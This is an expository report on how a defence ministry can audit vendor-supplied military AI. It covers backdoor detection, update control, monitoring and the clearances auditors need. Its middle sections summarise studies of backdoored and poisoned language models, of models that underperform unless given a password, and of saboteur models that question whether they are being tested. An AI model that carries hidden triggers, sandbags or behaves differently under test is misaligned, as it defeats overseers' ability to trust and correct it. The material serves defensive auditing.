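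Another proof shows that even auditors who have the weights and the training data could detect the backdoor only by solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of model that rely on randomly chosen features. They left open whether it holds for other common training methods, so their result does not show that a backdoor in a modern launcher detector would be undetectable. If the cryptographic assumptions are right, though, no practical test can find every backdoor in every type of model.

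A buyer may also be able to make a model safer without detecting a backdoor. It could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the developer followed an agreed procedure. This suits a buyer that only needs someone else's computers, but is much harder for one that also depends on the developer's expertise, as a defence ministry usually does. Adding random noise to every input can also disrupt a backdoor, but the defender needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the inputs are.

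### Poisoned training data

Someone other than the supplier could also plant a backdoor. Developers train language models on huge collections of public web pages, and an outsider may be able to add harmful examples, which researchers call poisoning. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not enough.

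In earlier studies, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Producing gibberish is a crude effect, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a subtle rule about missile launchers. In a related test, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. But if outsiders can poison a model with so few documents, even an honest supplier may not know what its own product contains, so a ministry can't rule out a backdoor by trusting the supplier.

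Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can learn the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger if that rule reached the model only through the labels on training examples. The defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. An attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked well for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

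This method is more useful after an incident than before one, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness used in training. A supplier can do either, unlike someone who only plants web pages. In principle, a ministry is therefore better placed to deal with a third party that has poisoned the supplier's data than with a dishonest supplier.

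### How often detection methods succeed

Methods that look for backdoors only by querying the model have had limited success. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), researchers repeatedly fed a model's output back to it as the next input and watched for suspicious behaviour. Across six language models, they found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of iterations, compared with 0.83 per cent when they repeated the same prompt. On one model, neither method found anything.

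For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and rarely admitted to it when asked. An automated AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts, with ten guesses per attempt. Its success rate rose to 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts.

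Tools that examined or altered the models' internals helped less, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. So a ministry that obtains a model's weights will not necessarily learn more about the model. The auditor in these experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger model or a human expert might have used the same tools better.

Microsoft has developed a backdoor scanner that needs the model files. Language models often memorise some of their training data, and *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that certain prompts can make a backdoored model repeat parts of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks the likely triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms, though its announcement gives no detection rate. The scanner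 works best if the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft has not yet tried it on models that process images, so it does not help with testing the launcher detector.

Triggers that are not fixed phrases may be harder to recover in this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, but only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

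The TrojAI programme compared backdoor detectors from several research teams over a number of years. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. The testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was roughly as good as guessing. An attacker who gets many chances can still use an unreliable backdoor. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, most detectors did almost as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones. The programme only covered models with up to about seven billion parameters, and many current models are far larger.

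A more recent method examines how further training has changed a model's weights. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it flagged all 50 backdoored models in one test. It also flagged two of six clean models at first, because the researchers had used a different training setting for them, but after a correction it flagged none. The models were small, and six clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. Under the formula for clean tests, zero false alarms in six is compatible with a true rate of up to 39 per cent. A ministry would want much stronger evidence that false alarms are rare before it accused an ally's company of sabotage.

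Other methods check individual inputs while the model is running. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that older methods of this kind recognised a simple trigger well but did little better than chance on one that depended on context. A new method was almost perfect on both.

If domestic staff find a backdoor, they may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because some of the vulnerability may remain after a repair. The ministry would probably have to reject the model.

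### Models that behave differently during a test

A system can also mislead testers by behaving differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with ordinary software, which reduced their emissions under the conditions of an official test. An AI model could learn similar behaviour in training.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could recognise models that deliberately underperform. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations formed two teams. One trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three had odd habits but no hidden abilities. The second team examined the models for 160 hours and classified only one of the five correctly, wrongly judging that all three harmless models were underperforming deliberately.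 After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing.

Training the models, which normally requires the weights, was more useful for removing deliberate underperformance than for detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the underperforming models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved a harmless model too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. A defence ministry would worry more about a detector that does well in tests and badly in service than about one that underperforms in tests, and training it to pass the test would not fix that problem.

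Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a better result at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor, working with an automated one, identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur. It had flagged signs of sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but lost these when summarising thousands of conversations.

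This task was easier because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour or recognise tests. Even so, one saboteur's written reasoning included the question of whether a request was real or a test.

A launcher detector could respond to any regular difference between test footage and real footage, such as a missing time stamp, even though it doesn't reason about tests. Domestic staff can reduce the risk by replaying recorded operational data in the usual format and at the usual speed. If they hold the weights, they can do this on a copy of the operational system without the supplier knowing. A supplier that hosts the model could recognise the ministry's test account and send that account's queries to a better version. Brundage and colleagues want level 2 auditors to develop statistical signatures that show whether the model they tested is the one in service.

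### Which claims testing supports

Testing can support a precise claim about performance. A minister could tell parliament that the ministry's own staff tested version 4.2 of the detector on 3,000 independent clips, and give its miss and false-alarm rates in each condition. The staff would have to repeat at least some of the tests after an update.

A claim about backdoors has to be more modest. The minister could say that staff searched the weights for six weeks and found no backdoors, but this means little unless parliament also knows how good the staff are at finding them. To measure that, one group of domestic staff could plant harmless backdoors in 20 copies of the detector and mix these with clean copies, and a second group could try to identify the altered ones. If the second group found only eight of the 20, its failure to find a backdoor in the supplier's version would be weak evidence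 that there is none. The exercise requires the weights and permission to alter copies of the model, so a ministry with access only to a hosted model cannot do it.

No test described here would justify telling parliament that the model contains no backdoor. The ministry can still limit the damage a backdoor could do, for instance by having a second detector from an unrelated supplier check the same video, or by requiring an analyst to look at the original footage before a strike. Reese and colleagues likewise recommend combining several safeguards. These precautions protect better against false targets than against missed ones, because analysts will not review footage that neither detector has flagged unless told to.

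## Checking updates and monitoring the system in service

If a minister tells parliament that domestic staff have tested version 4.2 of the launcher detector, that statement describes the system in use only until someone installs version 4.3. Palantir (2023) wrote that it could patch or change a service in 3.5 minutes on average. This is the company's own figure, but even a full day would be much shorter than a test campaign.

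The procedure for installing updates changes too. Palantir distributes its software with a tool called Apollo. Palantir's *What's new* (2026), the tool's change log, lists changes on seven days in June 2026, most of them minor. A change in May was more important. Apollo uses "modules" to control what is installed on a system and how it is configured, and until May a new version of a module spread instantly to every system that used it. Customers can now roll out new versions in stages, so an auditor's description of the procedure from April would have been out of date by June.

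### From the supplier to the classified network

Suppose the supplier has fixed a security flaw in the platform and retrained the launcher detector. Palantir's public documentation shows how such an update could reach a network with no outside connection, although a defence ministry may use stricter settings.

Palantir's *Export and Import* explains that a copy of Apollo outside the classified network packs the new releases into a file called a bundle. Everfox, a company that makes equipment for moving data between networks, describes the next steps in its brochure *Accelerating Software Adoption through Secure Pathways* (2025). Software scans the bundle for viruses and security problems, creates a record describing it, and adds a digital signature that would reveal any later change to the record. The bundle can then pass through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only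 one direction. On the other side, software verifies the record and repeats the scans.

A valid signature shows where the update came from, but the supplier will also sign an update to which its developers have added a backdoor. In Everfox's diagram, Palantir's transfer software does the scanning on both sides of the crossing. Domestic staff should therefore also compute the bundle's hash on a machine without the supplier's software and keep a copy, so they can prove later what they received. This is also their first chance to stop the update, by refusing to carry it across.

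Once the bundle is inside, Apollo opens a request listing the changes to the installation. Palantir's *Change requests on Environment import* states that Apollo approves most of these requests automatically, but an authorised person has to approve changes that affect security, such as new network rules. Palantir's *Guidelines for export and import* explains that certain components with special privileges lose those privileges on arrival, and somebody on the receiving side has to restore them. These defaults protect the network, but they would do little to stop an update that makes the detector worse. If a bundle lowered the score at which the software flags a vehicle, Apollo would presumably approve the change automatically, because it affects no network rule. A ministry that wants to control updates has to also require a person's approval for changes to models and their settings.

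The reviewers must accept or reject all of a bundle's changes to an installation together. If another bundle arrives during the review, Apollo adds its changes to the same request. If a new bundle arrived every week and a review took three weeks, the reviewers would never finish unless they held later bundles outside until the review was done.

### Trial installation and rollback

Before approving the update, domestic staff install it on a separate copy of the system and rerun the old tests, which engineers call regression testing. They should compare the two versions' results on each clip as well as their totals. Suppose version 4.2 found the launcher in 450 of 500 clips and version 4.3 finds it in 455. That net gain of five could mean that the new version found the launcher in 25 clips where the old one missed it, but missed it in 20 where the old one found it. If those 20 clips were all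 in snow, a brigade in snowy mountains should keep the old version.

The staff can then run version 4.3 on live drone video for a week without showing its results to operators. Analysts review the footage on which the two versions give different results, which is a small share of the total and the most informative part. If the new version does well, one unit gets it before the others.

The staff should also practise going back to version 4.2, because the new version may have stored data in a format that the old one can't read. Suppliers sometimes recall a release after finding a fault in it. In Apollo, recalling a module release stops further upgrades to it but doesn't remove it from systems that already have it, so domestic staff have to remove it themselves. Since March 2026, an administrator on the sending side has been able to choose whether to send the receiving system the reason for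 a recall. A ministry should insist on the reason, because the fault may mean its staff have to recheck last month's target lists.

Testing a security fix takes the staff time, and the flaw it repairs stays open in the meantime. An attacker who obtains the fix can compare it with the old version to find the flaw, so the danger may increase after the supplier releases the fix. Isolating the system reduces this danger, because the attacker must first get into its network.

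The ministry can ask the supplier to send security fixes separately from new models. Domestic staff could then install a fix after a day of basic tests and finish the remaining tests later, but they would install a retrained detector only after the full test campaign. They can compare hashes to confirm that a supposed security fix has not changed the detector's weights. They still need the basic tests because a fix can itself weaken security, as Britain learned from the Huawei patch that switched off a product's secondary defences.

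### Pinning a hosted model

Pinning means keeping a system on one version until the buyer decides to change it. A ministry that runs the software itself can do this by not installing updates. If the supplier hosts the model, the supplier can replace it under the same service name without sending the ministry a file.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines this as its central problem, looking at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. All nine also offered dated or numbered versions, and five documented names that a customer can pin. But none published a way for an outsider to verify that the model answering a query is the one described in the company's safety reports.

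Even if the weights stay the same, the company can change the standing instructions that the model receives with each query, the filters that block some answers, or the rules that send queries to different models. Abraham and Bucknall covered public commercial services, and a defence ministry might negotiate better terms. Their scoring was also done by one person. They found that better identification of versions is feasible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents, although a customer still has to trust that the host is running the version it names.

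### Monitoring without the supplier's help

Domestic staff can detect some changes and misuse with records that the supplier does not control.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs stored on machines that only domestic staff can alter | Who opened, changed or exported something, and when | Actions that the supplier's code never records |
| Recording of outgoing network traffic | Unexpected destinations, amounts or times | The contents of encrypted messages, and data that leave on a drive |
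| Supervised maintenance sessions | The commands an engineer enters and the files they open | What a program does after the engineer starts it |
| Weekly replay of known cases | Changes in the system's answers to those cases | Faults on other inputs |

Even the supplier's home country may not have good logs. In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer reviewed an early version of NGC2, a battlefield platform built around Anduril's software. According to a memo quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2025), the army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Anduril replied that the memo was outdated and that the company had already dealt with the concerns. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Logging could be incomplete in any of these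 applications. Auditors can measure this by performing 50 known actions, such as opening a file or changing a threshold, and counting how many appear in the logs.

On an isolated network, the ministry should investigate any attempt by the software to contact an outside address. On a connected one, it could require the supplier's traffic to pass through a state-run machine that decrypts and records it. This would reveal an ordinary document in a support request, but perhaps not information disguised as usage statistics.

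Apollo's maintenance terminals show how a ministry might supervise a vendor's engineers. Each session lasts at most four hours and by default gives the engineer read-only access to limited information. An administrator can grant extra rights, which expire automatically. If the administrator works for the vendor, the vendor is approving its own requests, so the role should go to a ministry employee who understands the commands well enough to know when to refuse one.

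According to Palantir's *Exporting Environments*, the sending copy of Apollo cannot receive reports on the system's health from an installation without an outside connection. This keeps operational information from the supplier, but domestic staff then have to notice failures themselves.

Replaying known cases is especially useful with a hosted model, because the ministry has no files to compare. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted language-model services and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between queries, so the researchers looked for shifts much larger than usual. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked several providers about earlier suspected changes,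 two would not share details and two did not reply.

A year of hourly checks on one service costs 14 cents at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used. But only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through a large marketplace returned the probabilities the checks need. The checks also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a supplier that recognised the test query could evade them.

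Another method needs only the text of the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes audits designed to detect a provider that secretly answers some queries with a different model. Each audit uses 200 queries and costs less than 16 cents in query fees. In 13 of 16 test settings, an audit had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting a substitute that handled a tenth of the queries. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent, so a ministry that ran the audit daily could still get about 25 false alarms a year. The models in these tests have public weights, so the auditors could score the replies on their own machines. A ministry could rarely do this with a supplier's proprietary model.

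Each week, staff could run the launcher detector on the same 50 marked clips. If the detector runs on the ministry's machines and nobody has changed it, its scores should be almost identical every time. These scores won't show whether the detector now misses launchers that the enemy has repainted, so staff also need to mark some recent footage every month.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). It later explained that it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

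The Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export. For years it had advised that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out, so a foreign ministry could not have read its terms.

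Suppose a European ministry had used Fable 5 to summarise intelligence reports inside a platform on its own servers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that such an order can also cover models embedded in internal tools, so the summaries would have stopped. The map and the launcher detector would have kept working if they did not depend on Fable 5. Anthropic's older models remained available, but unless the ministry's staff had already tested one, commanders would have had to choose between an untested model and none. If the ministry had held the weights on its own machines, it could have kept the model running, though the supplier might have needed a licence to send a repair.

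The damage to such a user would probably have been small, because Anthropic had released both models only three days earlier. A similar order after a year of daily use would be much more serious. Allied public bodies were not guaranteed access either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the companies Dragos and Cisco kept an earlier preview of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off.

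Fable 5 also came back with a new filter that sends blocked requests to an older model and blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic announced the change, but a ministry that resumed work with its test results from early June would have been relying on tests of a different system with the same name.

### Running the system with the supplier disconnected

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a supplier can influence an armed force in five ways. It can withdraw its product, build its own restrictions into the model, or change the version. It may also know more than the customer about why the system gave an answer, and staff may gradually adapt their work to what the product allows. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence of how strong these effects are.

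Wei and Shu want the state to own the software that distributes tasks, applies rules and keeps logs, so that it can replace any supplier's model. This would help if one model became unavailable, but a ministry that bought that software from Palantir would still depend on Palantir. They also suggest asking whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

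A ministry can investigate this with an exercise similar to disconnecting F-35s from the American networks. Domestic staff begin with a copy of the system, close every vendor account, block all connections to the supplier, and set the clock three months ahead. Licences and security certificates that need renewal by then should fail on the copy, where the failures do no harm. After the staff have dealt with these failures, a brigade uses the real system on a training area for two weeks without the supplier's help. The organisers introduce problems that would normally lead to a call to the supplier, such as a drone feed that arrives in a new format. They record which functions stop, how long repairs take, and how many hidden launchers the brigade finds compared with a normal exercise. The brigade also works without the software for one day, which shows how much its staff depend on it.

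Two weeks are too short to show the effects of a year without updates. Domestic staff can estimate these by running last year's detector on this month's footage. If it finds 80 of every 100 launchers and the current version finds 92, the brigade might miss about 12 more launchers in every 100 after a year without updates, provided the enemy keeps changing its equipment at the same pace.

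## Auditors, skills and security clearances

Testing each update, reading the logs and running the system without its supplier all take staff time. The staff need several skills, and most need a security clearance before they can see the system with real data in it.

### The people an audit team needs

For the launcher detector, a software security specialist would rebuild the platform from its source code and attack a copy of it. A machine-learning engineer would examine the weights and look for shortcuts the model has learned. A statistician would work out how many clips the test needs and whether they count as independent trials.

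These three could still design a test from which a brigade learns very little. They need a colleague who has flown drones or analysed their video and knows how high crews fly in bad weather and which alerts a tired operator ignores. A military lawyer has to judge what a given false-alarm rate means for a strike near a village. Somebody also has to know the contract, because the supplier may refuse any request that the contract doesn't support.

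Karner and colleagues describe a similar mix of technical, legal, ethical and military knowledge, and list its shortage among the obstacles to checking defence AI in Britain. One person can sometimes do two of these jobs, but few people are good at both finding hidden functions in code and judging whether 500 clips are enough.

The need for a clearance then rules out many candidates. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), many people who study or work on AI in Britain are not British nationals. Toby Breckon, a professor of computer vision at Durham University, told the committee that few computer science graduates go into defence. His own postgraduates often find well-paid jobs in city centres, with flexible hours and the freedom to publish. Auditors cannot publish the faults they find in a secret targeting system,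 and may have little to show their next employer.

Many officers and officials already hold a clearance, but they would need years to learn machine learning properly, and armed forces tend to move officers to a new post every two or three years.

A ministry can ease the problem by dividing the work. The supplier's source code may be a trade secret rather than a state secret, so the person who reads it may need a lower clearance than the person who replays recent drone video. A statistician can plan much of a test from a written description of the conditions. But whoever combines the results needs access to nearly everything.

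### Clearance in Britain

British auditors can get a security clearance only if the department responsible for their post sponsors the application. The department also decides which level the post requires, and UK Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, runs the checks. The government's guidance, *National security vetting*, describes the levels. Three matter most to an audit team, and each includes the checks in the rows above it.

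| Level | Checks | What the holder may see |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which is not formally a clearance | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Ordinary official information; secret material only exceptionally and under supervision |
| Security Check (SC) | Security questionnaire, spent convictions, credit history, records of the Security Service (MI5) | Secret material regularly; top secret material occasionally, under supervision |
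| Developed Vetting (DV) | Full review of finances, a long interview, interviews with people who know the applicant | Top secret material regularly, including material under a codeword |

An enhanced form of the Security Check adds an interview and a closer review of the applicant's finances. Departments use it for certain posts, including some that give unusual access to particular information systems. An administrator of a military AI platform could well hold such a post.

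HM Treasury's *Security and Nationality Requirements* explains that citizens of Commonwealth and European Economic Area countries can apply for about 75 per cent of civil service posts, and the rest are open only to British nationals. The Treasury normally wants applicants to have lived in Britain for at least three years, because investigators otherwise have too little to check.

Even the highest clearance only makes an auditor eligible to see information. Whoever controls the information must also accept that the auditor needs it for a specific task, a principle known as need-to-know. A unit could therefore deny a fully vetted auditor access to its drone archive by arguing that operations don't require an audit. The ministry can prevent this by stating in the auditors' terms of appointment which records they need.

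UKSV aims to complete 85 per cent of Security Checks within 25 days and 85 per cent of DV cases within 95 days, but it has sometimes fallen far short. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that UKSV completed only 7 per cent of DV cases on time in April 2022, and that the number of DV cases in hand reached 14,600 that June.

Performance has since recovered. Jarvis (2025), a Cabinet Office minister, told parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that UKSV was meeting all its targets. Five months later, an MP asked for the longest wait in the previous two years, and Jarvis (2026) replied in *Defence* that detailed figures could not be published on security grounds. Outsiders therefore don't know how long the slowest 15 per cent of cases take, and a ministry that recruits seven auditors at DV level can expect about one of them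 to be in that group.

The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* warns that DV can take more than six months. The employer may also need time to decide after UKSV has finished. At Britain's nuclear regulator this took 12 days on average, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024). Lower levels of clearance are quicker. The Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?* says 75 per cent of its clearances take no more than 38 calendar days.

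### Clearance in the United States and the Netherlands

The United States has three levels of security clearance, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and requires separate approval for access to especially sensitive intelligence. Only citizens can hold a full clearance, although a foreigner with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access. An employer sponsors the applicant, investigators check the applicant's background, and an adjudicator decides whether the findings are acceptable.

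The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency publishes clearance processing times for employees of defence contractors, so its figures show how long vendor staff wait. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, counting only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. The agency has since switched to an average of all cases. ClearanceJobs reports that a Secret clearance now takes 197 days and a Top Secret clearance 243 (20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision).

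Because the method changed, the newer figures do not prove that the process has slowed down. *DCSA Processing Times*, by Jones, gives the official time for a Top Secret clearance across the whole US government as 205 days in the first quarter. Jones also noticed that officials published a time of 104 days for Secret clearances in that quarter and later published 92, without mentioning the revision. A ministry that compares its own delays with American ones needs to know which cases and which steps each figure covers.

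In the Netherlands, the intelligence services issue a "statement of no objection" for a particular sensitive post. They must legally decide within eight weeks, though they can extend this in some cases. They may refuse if they cannot find out enough about an applicant's years abroad, even if they have found nothing against the applicant. This can be a problem for AI specialists, who often study or work in several countries.

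### Why a clearance does not open another country's systems

NATO members vet their own citizens and certify the results to each other. A Dutch officer with the right certificate can therefore read NATO secrets without British or American vetting. But each country decides who may see its national secrets, and it can mark a document for its own citizens only. A Dutch auditor has no right to open such a document, whatever their clearance level.

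The restriction can affect a ministry's own system. A Dutch target list might combine launcher detections with radio intercepts that an ally shared for operations but not for software testing. The auditors would then need the ally's permission to use the intercepts.

American suppliers must also follow the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules cover weapons, software directly related to them, and "technical data", roughly the information needed to design, build, test, operate or repair them. A company normally needs the department's approval before it shows any of this to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Helping a foreigner test or operate a weapon can also require approval. A supplier's engineer who answers a Dutch auditor's question about the launcher detector could break American law if the existing approval doesn't cover the answer.

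ITAR covers only some military software. A module that matches targets with missiles may fall under it, while a data platform that the supplier also sells to banks may fall under the Commerce Department's export rules. Auditors should ask the supplier in writing which rules apply to each component, since an engineer who is unsure will probably say nothing.

An approval for the Dutch ministry does not automatically cover everyone who works there. Under ITAR, giving technical data to a person with several nationalities counts as giving it to each of those countries. An exemption lets regular employees of an approved foreign organisation receive unclassified data if they hold a clearance from the country they work in, or if their employer has checked them for ties to countries under American arms restrictions. A German specialist on loan to the Dutch team might not count as a regular employee,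 and would then need separate approval.

Since September 2024, an exemption for the AUKUS defence partnership has let approved organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States exchange many items controlled by ITAR, the US arms export rules, without a licence for each transfer. The exemption excludes a list of sensitive technologies and does not oblige companies to share anything. But a British auditor may now get an answer from a willing American supplier sooner than a Dutch auditor with the same question.

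### Evidence on British capacity

Witnesses told the Defence Committee in early 2024 that the British defence ministry had knowledgeable people at every level, but described them as "pocket experts" who worked in isolation. The research organisation RAND Europe told the committee that technical knowledge of AI was concentrated in the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Defence AI Centre, while the officials with authority to buy worked elsewhere. About forty senior leaders had taken a digital course, but it then included a single session on AI.

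*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the UK Ministry of Defence cannot properly apply its own AI assurance rules to a purchase unless its buyers understand the technology. An audit team can advise the buyers, but it may find out only after the contract is signed that the supplier never promised to deliver the test logs.

The intelligence agencies are further ahead. Karner and colleagues report that the agencies adopted AI early, when there were few outside firms to hire, and so trained their own staff to check it. One intelligence organisation audits models in-house and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tests. GCHQ has published Bailo, a tool that keeps a record of each model and takes it through a technical and a policy review. Karner and colleagues relied on public documents and 15 interviews, so their account may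 miss weaknesses that nobody mentioned. Still, it suggests that a state can build this expertise if it starts early and pays for it.

The Defence Committee found very little information on how many specialists the ministry thinks it needs, and recommended a survey of skills gaps. Mian (2026), the top official at the technology department, wrote in a July letter to MPs that the government as a whole also had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills. The government wants digital specialists to make up 10 per cent of the civil service by 2030, twice today's share.

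Government pay makes it harder to recruit technical staff. The historian Lawrence Freedman told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that some people would have to almost halve their pay to leave a private company for an important government technology job. The National Audit Office's *The digital strategy for defence* had already found that the Ministry of Defence could not match private salaries, and that technologists thought its hiring and clearance process took too long.

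The ministry has since introduced supplements of up to £18,000 a year for some digital staff. Its second most senior official told the Defence Committee that this brought their pay to the median private-sector rate. But someone who can find backdoors in model weights can probably earn far more than the median digital worker. Mian promised further reforms to digital pay by the end of the financial year.

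The ministry is trying to hire these specialists while it shrinks. It cut its headcount by 880 in 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026), and aims to reduce civil service costs by at least 10 per cent by 2030, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. Neither figure shows that any auditors have left, but a manager cutting posts will find it hard to create seven new ones. Among military personnel, recruitment rose and departures fell in the year to October 2025, but a minister acknowledged that the forces still struggle to keep engineering, cyber and digital specialists (UK Defence Journal's *MoD points to early gains in retaining military engineers*).

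Suppliers also compete for the ministry's people. openDemocracy's *The great Ministry of Defence-to-Palantir pipeline* reported that Palantir hired three senior civil servants from the defence ministry and a former armed forces minister in 2025. Palantir said it requires staff to follow the rules on such appointments, and the ministry said it checks them. As far as published accounts show, none of the four was an auditor.

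An auditor who left to work for the supplier would take along knowledge of which clips the ministry uses and which faults its tests tend to miss. A two-year ban on such moves would reduce this risk but could also put off good applicants, especially if defence follows the advice of Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, and hires specialists from industry for four to six years at a time. The ministry could pay auditors for part of the ban, or limit it to suppliers whose products they have examined.

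There is little comparable evidence from other countries. The Dutch ministry relies on outside hires for a quarter of its IT staff, which suggests that it too lacks specialists, but this figure doesn't show how many people could audit an AI model.

Political pressure may help produce auditors. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the British public sector's dependence on a few large technology suppliers, including Palantir. In October the government agreed to write a strategy to reduce such dependence and strengthen its internal capacity, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The strategy would not produce auditors if it only added staff to run software.

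### A staffing calculation

As an illustration, a ministry might have four vendor-operated systems that each get twelve releases a year. If the audit team spends six person-weeks on each release, the audits take 4 × 12 × 6 = 288 person-weeks a year. If an auditor works 44 weeks a year, the ministry needs about 6.5 full-time auditors.

Suppose that a fifth of the auditors leave each year and that each replacement needs nine months to get a clearance. On average, 15 per cent of posts (0.2 × 0.75) would then be unfilled, so the ministry would need 7.7 posts to keep an average of 6.5 auditors at work.

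Published figures can replace some of these assumptions, though none comes from an actual audit team. Some years ago the Public Accounts Committee reported yearly turnover of nearly 15 per cent in five important military trades (ITPro's *British armed forces lack IT professionals, report MPs*). A Top Secret clearance in the United States takes 243 days on average, or about eight months. The last row of the table adds three months to find a candidate and three for the new auditor to learn the systems, both guesses.

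| Assumptions | Posts falling vacant each year | Months without a useful replacement | Capacity missing | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 20% | 9 | 15% | 7.7 |
| Military turnover and American clearance time | 15% | 8 | 10% | 7.3 |
| Original turnover, with time for hiring and learning | 20% | 14 | 23% | 8.5 |

The six person-weeks per release matter far more than the clearance time. The Huawei centre completed about one product evaluation per employee per year, and at that rate 48 releases would need about 45 people. Those evaluations covered whole products, so checking an update should take less work, but a major release could easily take more than six person-weeks. The ministry can reduce the number of releases it must check by accepting new models only four times a year.

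An average vacancy rate also hides how often a small team lacks a speciality. Suppose the ministry has seven auditors, each with a different speciality, and each post is vacant 15 per cent of the time. If the vacancies are unrelated, all seven posts are filled only about 32 per cent of the time (0.85⁷), so the team lacks at least one speciality for about two thirds of the year. Without the statistician, the others can keep running tests but may misjudge what the results prove.

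While new recruits wait for their security clearances, they can practise on a copy of the software that contains no secret data, film launchers and lorries on a training area, or write the programs that score the tests. This shortens the time they need to learn the systems once they are cleared.

### Ways to find more auditors

Two allies that use the same product could pool their teams. With two people in each speciality and the same vacancy rate as before, at least one expert in every field would be at work about 85 per cent of the time. The allies could also inspect shared code once instead of twice, although each country would still have to test its own settings and data. The Defence Committee has urged the AUKUS countries to set up multinational centres of excellence, mainly to develop AI together. The F-35 partners already share laboratories.

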